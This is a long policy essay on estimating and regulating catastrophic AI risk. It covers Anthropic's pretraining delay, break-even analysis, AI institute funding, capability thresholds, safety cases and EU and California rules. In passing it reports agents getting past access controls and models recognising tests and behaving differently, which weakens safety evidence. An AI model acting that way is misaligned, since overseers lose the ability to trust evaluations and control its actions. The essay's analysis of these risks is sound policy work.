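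2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × experiments).
3. Without extra experiments, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
4. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive.

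If better models then speed up research again, progress could accelerate further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Her conclusion would be too strong if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments, or if gains on tasks with clear answers did not carry over to harder work.

Faster progress also makes a risk estimate go out of date sooner. METR's time horizon for AI tasks would grow about 3.3-fold during a year-long study if it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, and almost elevenfold if it doubled twice as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

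Reviewers can dispute parts of an assessment within months, even when they accept its main conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What is a six-week delay worth?

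On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if he is unhappy with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

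Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use better methods than it had in November. It mainly loses the extra speed that its researchers would have gained from having the next model sooner. Suppose that model would make research 5% faster. Working without it for 42 days would then cost

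42 × (1 − 1/1.05) = 2 days

If the new model would make research 50% faster, the loss would be 14 days. If Anthropic stopped research altogether, it would lose all 42. Using the idle chips for experiments would reduce the loss. The effect on the world also depends on competitors. If another company is going to reach dangerous capabilities first, delaying Anthropic alone may not change the date those capabilities arrive.

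Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for its own AI research. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is trying 14. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. These are the AI Futures Project's estimates:

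| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
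| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

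All these estimates are in days, and nobody has a reliable way to convert days of delay into deaths avoided. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock think his proposals would not gain that much time. Even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before, the six weeks might still be worthwhile if better security halved the chance that someone would steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Estimating that benefit would require knowing the chance of such a theft with and without the extra work, whereas NASA's 2003 team had the equivalent figures for telescopes.

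### Moving an asteroid on purpose

Even asteroids become a partly human hazard once people can move them. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Asteroids pass near Earth much more often than they hit it, so more of them could be misused than would need to be deflected.

Suppose a device can shift where an asteroid passes Earth by up to ten Earth radii. Ignoring gravity, someone could use it to steer any asteroid passing within 11 radii of Earth's centre into the planet. A circle of that size has 121 times Earth's cross-section, so for every asteroid already on course to hit, someone could redirect 120 others. An object large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits about once in a million years, but one would come within the device's range about every 8,000 years.

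Sagan and Ostro concluded that building an asteroid deflection system too early might create a greater danger than the asteroids. The natural risk is about one in a million a year, so they would be right if the yearly chance of deliberate misuse were higher than that. Astronomers can't measure that chance with telescopes. There are good reasons to think it is low, since redirecting a large asteroid would probably take years, other countries might notice and push it back, and a government bent on mass destruction could use nuclear weapons instead. But these are judgements about people, like those AI forecasters have to make throughout. Searching for asteroids carries much less of this risk, and finding a dangerous one early would let governments wait to build a deflection system until they need it.

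### Terrorism and nuclear war

Insurers sell cover against terrorism even though attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, modelling companies combined engineering simulations of explosions with experts' judgements about how often attacks would happen. Gordon Woo used game theory to estimate how attackers would move to easier targets as governments protected the obvious ones.

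Terrorism models are fairly good at estimating the damage from a truck bomb of a given size at a given address. An insurer can use that estimate to limit how many buildings it covers in one district. The frequency of attacks is much less certain, but insurers can tolerate this because most policies last only a year, after which they can raise the price or withdraw. In the United States, the government also agreed, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, to pay most of the insured losses from a very large attack. The fact that insurers set a price therefore doesn't prove that they know the risk of the worst events.

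Nuclear war is closer to an AI catastrophe, because there has never been an exchange between nuclear powers. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to full-scale war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He then gave a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation to full-scale war:

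3/50 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year

If the yearly risk stayed constant, this would mean a chance of 2% to 39% over a century. The historical record can't narrow that range, because the absence of such a war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 rules out only yearly risks above about 4%. The risk also hasn't stayed constant. The Cuban crisis alarmed Soviet and American leaders enough that they set up a direct communications link in 1963, which may have made later crises less dangerous.

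Hellman still had advantages that AI forecasters lack. He could study real crises, and physicists knew what the weapons would do. He was mostly uncertain about what leaders would decide under pressure. The two governments agreed on the link, and later on limits to their arsenals, without first agreeing on the probability of war.

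## Can AI safety spending be justified without an agreed probability?

Break-even analysis is a formal way to justify a cheap precaution, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, without knowing how likely the disaster is. An analyst calculates how likely the disaster must be for the precaution to be worth its cost, then asks whether the true probability could be lower. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this method to evaluate counterterrorism rules because nobody can forecast attacks with confidence.

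If a programme removes some share of the yearly risk that AI kills everyone in a country, then

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of risk removed × population × VSL)

The United States has about 340 million people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly $10 million. For a programme that costs $10 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk, the result is

$10 billion / (0.01 × 340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.03% a year

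If the programme removes only 0.01% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 3% a year. The answer depends on the programme's effect as much as on its cost:

| Yearly cost | Break-even if it removes 1% of the risk | Break-even if it removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% a year | 3% a year |
| $1 billion | 0.003% a year | 0.3% a year |
| $10 million | 0.00003% a year | 0.003% a year |

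In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was equivalent to about 0.005% a year among superforecasters and about 0.04% among AI experts. A $10 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk would be justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If it removes 0.01%, it would not be justified on either. A $10 million programme would be justified in all four cases, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on cheap measures.

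At $10 million per life, a programme costing $10 billion a year has to prevent 1,000 expected American deaths a year, which means lowering the yearly chance of everyone dying by about 3 in a million. Estimating that reduction directly is safer than estimating the risk and the programme's effect separately. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the yearly risk is 1% and the programme removes 0.01% of it. If it is easy, the yearly risk is 0.01% and the programme removes 1% of it. In both cases the programme lowers the risk by one in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion. Someone who averaged the risks, averaged the effects and multiplied the two averages would get $87 billion and wrongly approve the programme.

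The asteroid search passed this test easily. Even the most expensive system that could meet the 2003 target would have cost about $20 million a year over 20 years. To pass, it had to prevent only about 12 casualties a year, and the team expected it to prevent 270.

### How much would economists spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. His model has a single risk of extinction that arrives after ten years, and people can spend money beforehand to reduce it. In his baseline case, the risk is 1%, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half:

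remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^y

Here y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. With a VSL of $10 million and no value placed on future generations, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not name the exact figure, but put it at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

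These amounts look far too high for the benefits that Jones assumes. Spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. In a population of 340 million, that would avoid 850,000 expected deaths, worth $8.5 trillion. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in the model, would each return only about 38 cents. The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' output but values a life in single years of consumption, which understates the cost about tenfold. With consistent units, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero, and the risk would have to exceed about 2.6% for the first dollar to pay for itself.

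A modest programme could still be worthwhile. Jones's assumptions imply that $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the total risk, which is the pessimistic case in the table above, but he chose his figure for illustration. The first billions spent in a neglected field might remove much more, though nobody has measured how much.

*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk of doom. But this is an upper limit on the value of a remedy that removes the risk completely, and no one is offering such a remedy.

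In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley start from a list of policies and propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years to prevent disasters that would kill at least five billion people. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion. Nearly all of that is for biological threats, including vaccines and a network that checks waste water for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

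They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at a deliberately low VSL of $7 million. They assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. On these figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.06 points. With the government's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, a reduction of 0.025 points would be enough.

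Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point assumption with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match what is known about this one, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They consider this a low bar, and their own best guess is 0.5 points. They also cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that imply a total risk of about 1.85% per decade, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about a twentieth of it. But Ord's estimates are judgements too. The result for the whole package is also of little use for judging the AI spending, which is only about 3% of the cost. On its own, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade.

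These are the sources of the main inputs in the two AI-related analyses and in NASA's asteroid study:

| Input | Asteroid study (2003) | Jones | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Telescope counts and orbits | Assumed, with surveys as a guide | Published judgements |
| Deaths | Simulations, with some judgement | Everyone, by definition | At least 5 billion, by definition |
| Effect of spending | Simulated searches, with deflection assumed to work | Assumed | Assumed |
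| Cost | Engineering estimates | Calculated by the model | Budget requests and proposals |
| Value of a life | Studies of what people pay for safety | The same kind of studies | The same kind of studies |

The value of a life is therefore the best-measured input in the AI analyses, though many people find it the strangest.

### Where cost-benefit analysis strains

If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. But NASA's 2003 team warned that this figure does not apply when someone's risk of death changes "from one to zero". Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death, and at that price the lives of all Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion, more than a hundred times the country's yearly output.

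The $10 billion programme avoids this problem because it would cost each American about $29 a year for a 3-in-a-million reduction in risk, and people make choices like that all the time. Jones's calculation is harder to defend because avoiding a 1% risk at the same rate would cost each person $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head. The VSL also gives 1,000 separate deaths the same weight as a 3-in-a-million chance that everyone dies at once. Many people would think the chance of everyone dying is worse, but studies of wages can't show how much worse.

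The economist Martin Weitzman raised a further difficulty when writing about climate change. His "dismal theorem" of 2009 shows that expected harm can be unlimited when the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly. Suppose every tenfold drop in people's consumption does ten times as much harm as the one before. Suppose also that the chance of a fall to a tenth of today's level is 1%, to a hundredth 0.2% and to a thousandth 0.04%, and so on. Each outcome is a fifth as likely as the last but ten times as harmful, so it adds twice as much expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If each outcome were a twentieth as likely as the last, the total would be finite. Nobody has data on such extremes, so the choice between a fifth and a twentieth is a guess.

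The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the harm can also grow without limit. An analyst who puts a finite value on extinction, as Jones does, gets a finite answer, but that answer may depend mostly on the value chosen.

Including future generations makes this value much larger. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Someone who counts trillions of possible descendants could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use that argument, because voters would reject the resulting taxes and cuts to medical care and pensions. They suggest asking how much living people would pay to protect future ones. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges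 from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. This keeps the analysis within ordinary practice, but future people then count only as much as present people care about them.

Limits on AI also have drawbacks that no safety budget includes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulating AI now for existential risks would block progress that "delivers extraordinary benefits". Some of those benefits could be lives saved. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths and a rule delayed it by one year, 150,000 more people would die. To save as many lives on average, the rule would have to lower the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 1 in 2,300, whatever value is placed on a life. Jones reports that in his earlier model, fairly large risks were worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

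According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would not require a full cost-benefit test where the damage could be catastrophic. He asks only that regulators achieve their goal in the cheapest way. This approach doesn't require an exact probability, but somebody still has to choose the goal.

Some choices about how to pursue AI safety don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A regulator who wants more safety research has to decide whether to take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan measures the loss from either choice by the services that customers lose. Taking computing power from customers doesn't change the pace of AI development.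 Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but makes customers wait longer for better models.

Gan ran the model with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and again with a 25% chance. With the same limit on lost services, shifting resources from customer services to safety research cut the risk to 51% in the first case and 14% in the second. Capability research became the better source of those resources at the same point in both cases, because a higher risk raises the benefit of drawing on either source without changing their ranking. The probability would still matter to a regulator deciding how much service customers should lose. The model's percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumption about how fast safety research reduces the danger.

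### Would the same argument justify anything?

Supporters of more spending say that uncertainty about the probability doesn't justify inaction when the break-even value is so low. The US government's AI testing centre received $10 million in 2026, so it has to save one expected American life a year to break even. On the superforecasters' estimate, AI causes about 17,000 expected American deaths a year, so the centre would break even by removing one part in 17,000 of the risk. A sceptic who opposes the centre on grounds of cost has to argue that this estimate is too high by orders of magnitude or that the centre does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

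But similar arithmetic could justify spending on imaginary dangers. Somebody could claim that radio signals from Earth will provoke an alien attack and ask for $10 million a year to reduce the signals. The programme would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone dying by 3 in a billion, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't. A government that funded every such request would go bankrupt.

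The best reply is that a programme must be more likely to help than to harm. Radio silence might prevent an alien attack, or it might stop friendly aliens from warning us about another danger, and there is no evidence either way. With AI, investigators have observed some early steps towards a loss of control, such as agents getting past access controls, and researchers can test whether a safeguard stops them. This doesn't guarantee that every AI safety programme helps, and Gan notes that safety research can also make AI more capable. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its average effect is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk, so the break-even probability is five times higher.

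A programme that breaks even may also be a poor use of money. At its break-even point, the $10 billion programme saves a life for every $10 million, whereas charities that distribute mosquito nets can save one for several thousand dollars. Governments don't usually compare domestic safety with foreign aid in this way, but they have to choose among domestic programmes, and a programme can break even without being the best of them.

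Shulman and Thornley have a stronger defence for the pandemic part of their package, because it would also help against disasters that people have already experienced. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost, even if an engineered plague never comes. Some AI safety work can be justified in the same way. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a leading model available to everyone would add $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. If that is roughly right, a testing centre with a $100 million budget would pay for itself by preventing 0.15% of the added losses. Insurers and police can check such a claim, but this argument supports only work that also reduces ordinary crime.

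### What governments actually spend

Congress gave NEO Surveyor, an infrared asteroid telescope, $300 million in fiscal 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The White House had asked for $266.3 million. A House bill would give the telescope $283.7 million in fiscal 2027, the American Geophysical Union reports (AGU, 2026). NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) puts the agency's total planetary defence spending at $296.7 million in fiscal 2024.

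The American AI testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That money came from the $55 million Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The UK's science and technology department planned to spend more on its AI Security Institute, with £66 million (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

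A single asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor, therefore received about three times as much in a year as the two governments' AI institutes combined. Part of the gap is temporary, because the telescope is still under construction. NASA expected its planetary defence budget to fall to $81 million in fiscal 2028, close to what Britain's institute will receive. AI companies also pay for safety research, which these totals exclude.

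A better explanation for the funding gap is that Congress knows what it is buying with a telescope. NASA can say how many asteroids NEO Surveyor should find and by when, but nobody can say how much risk another $10 million for CAISI would remove. The relative size of the two dangers doesn't explain the gap. Stokes and colleagues put the remaining asteroid risk at about 180 casualties a year worldwide, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year. AI would still be the larger danger if that estimate were a thousand times too high.

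CAISI may get more money anyway. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11 million and sets out a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A bill before the House would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need close to $100 million and proposed an amendment for that amount, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

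## What can take the place of a probability in rules and company decisions?

Congress can put off a decision about a testing centre's budget, but an AI company with a finished model soon has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic makes that decision using capability thresholds, rather than by comparing a probability of catastrophe with an allowed maximum. These thresholds are levels of AI ability that trigger stated safeguards or limits once a model reaches them.

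Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use one capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then has to maintain filters against dangerous requests, restrict access and protect the model from theft.

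People can agree to such a rule while disagreeing about how likely an attack is. Building codes similarly require sprinklers in towers above a certain height, whatever the chance of a fire in any one tower. But the officials who chose the height had records of thousands of fires, and Anthropic has no comparable record of attacks with AI-designed weapons.

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that it made no sense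 to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Reaching a threshold now leads to planned safeguards and public reports. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, for the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

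On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had judged a day earlier, in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold. The statements can both be true because the safety report's judgment was about a single model, while the announcement was about the company's future research.

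A company that waits for proof of faster progress may adopt its safeguards too late, because benchmarks show the acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Acting on a forecast can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because the company hasn't named the future models it has in mind, or disclosed how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from passing on forecasts for future models.

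Waiting for observations might not have settled the question either. METR used figures from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the choice of method can determine whether the estimate reaches the threshold.

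Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. Once the company has models past the research threshold, it must get outside review of any report whose redactions would stop the public from judging its conclusions. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete version and publishes comments on it.

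METR has already done similar work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. It had weaker terms for a lighter review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

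### How low is "low"?

Anthropic also rates risks in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November.

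These words show which way a risk has moved, but not how far. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by giving each phrase a range, so that "very unlikely" means 10% or less. For catastrophes, such a scale would need many more steps. If an event would kill a million people, a 10% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance means one, yet both would count as "very unlikely".

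A rating can also stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 both have a "low" rating, though the evidence about the newer model is harder to interpret. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. If the model behaved better because of it, the tests understate the real risk.

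### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a similar argument with eight main claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, an examination of the actual training, and alignment tests. Each line alone supports only a judgment that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

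The four lines of evidence are weaker together if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each line cuts the odds fourfold. If the lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, all four lines might look reassuring for that reason alone. Together they would then be little stronger than one line, and the risk would fall only to about 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

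Some safety cases hold only if every claim in them is true. If ten independent claims are each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the authors would have to be 99.9% sure of each claim. Touzet and colleagues add that authors often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, they might replace "this model would not sabotage its successor" with "this model committed no sabotage in 500 tests".

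The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson thinks people who write safety cases should try to show that their system is unsafe. Outside reviewers can do the same with a published safety case by challenging one claim at a time, but they can't if they are told only that the risk is "low".

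### What would a threshold need?

NASA's team derived the 140-metre goal from a curve of risk against asteroid size, and astronomers can measure how close they are to reaching it. A capability threshold would similarly need a measurement that outsiders can repeat and a curve showing how expected harm grows with that measurement.

It would also need a stable definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established risk management sets the criteria for an acceptable risk before analysing the risk, and finds that safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit this framework. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. The July revision dealt with a real ambiguity by specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped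 up research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were slowing down.

Pretraining loss may be the best candidate for a repeatable measurement. Like perplexity, to which it is closely related, it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki has published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that people need better ways to track AI progress and sees this as a promising one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to cross a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, so they would have to define and measure that milestone too.

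Pachocki accepts that different companies' figures are difficult to compare. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on a sample of its own code. Loss on that sample fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, models would reach a limit set 0.15 below the present level in about one year, compared with almost seven years at the old rate.

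Loss also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from later reinforcement learning. Still, Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a definite number. Companies could use such a limit to slow down together, but without a curve relating loss to harm, they couldn't use it to work out how much of a slowdown the danger justifies.

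### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who sign it agree to model each systemic risk, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and to estimate its probability and severity in either words or numbers.

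Signatories also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no maximum probability. They define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, they must reduce it before going ahead.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

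California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability, so a company must judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material". Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models. California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking this framework, but they decide what goes into it. According to GovAI, company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

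In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, instead of using California's definition, so a "low" risk under the policy doesn't necessarily mean a low chance of 50 deaths. The company deals with SB 53 in a separate document.

### Starting from a tolerable risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits. A failure that would normally destroy an airliner must have less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, an increase of about 1 in 2 million a year.

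Touzet and colleagues outline a similar system for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits society had set in advance. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more cautious version in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Companies would use tolerable levels of risk to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because a model's abilities are easier to assess than its probability of causing harm.

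Suppose a government will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If 20 groups would try each year, each group's chance of success can be at most about 1 in 200,000. An analyst must then find the test score at which a model would raise a group's chance to that level. If experts' estimates of that chance differ a hundredfold, the same limit could justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

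Critics of a numerical limit have a good argument from aviation. Aviation regulators don't assign probabilities to software errors, because engineers would have to run a program for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to see whether it fails once in that time. Instead, regulators require stricter development and checking where a failure would be more serious. An AI model is harder to check than ordinary aircraft software because nobody wrote its internal logic line by line. A numerical limit would also give companies a motive to choose whichever estimate passes. But it would at least force a government to state how much risk it accepts, which neither the EU's code nor SB 53 does.

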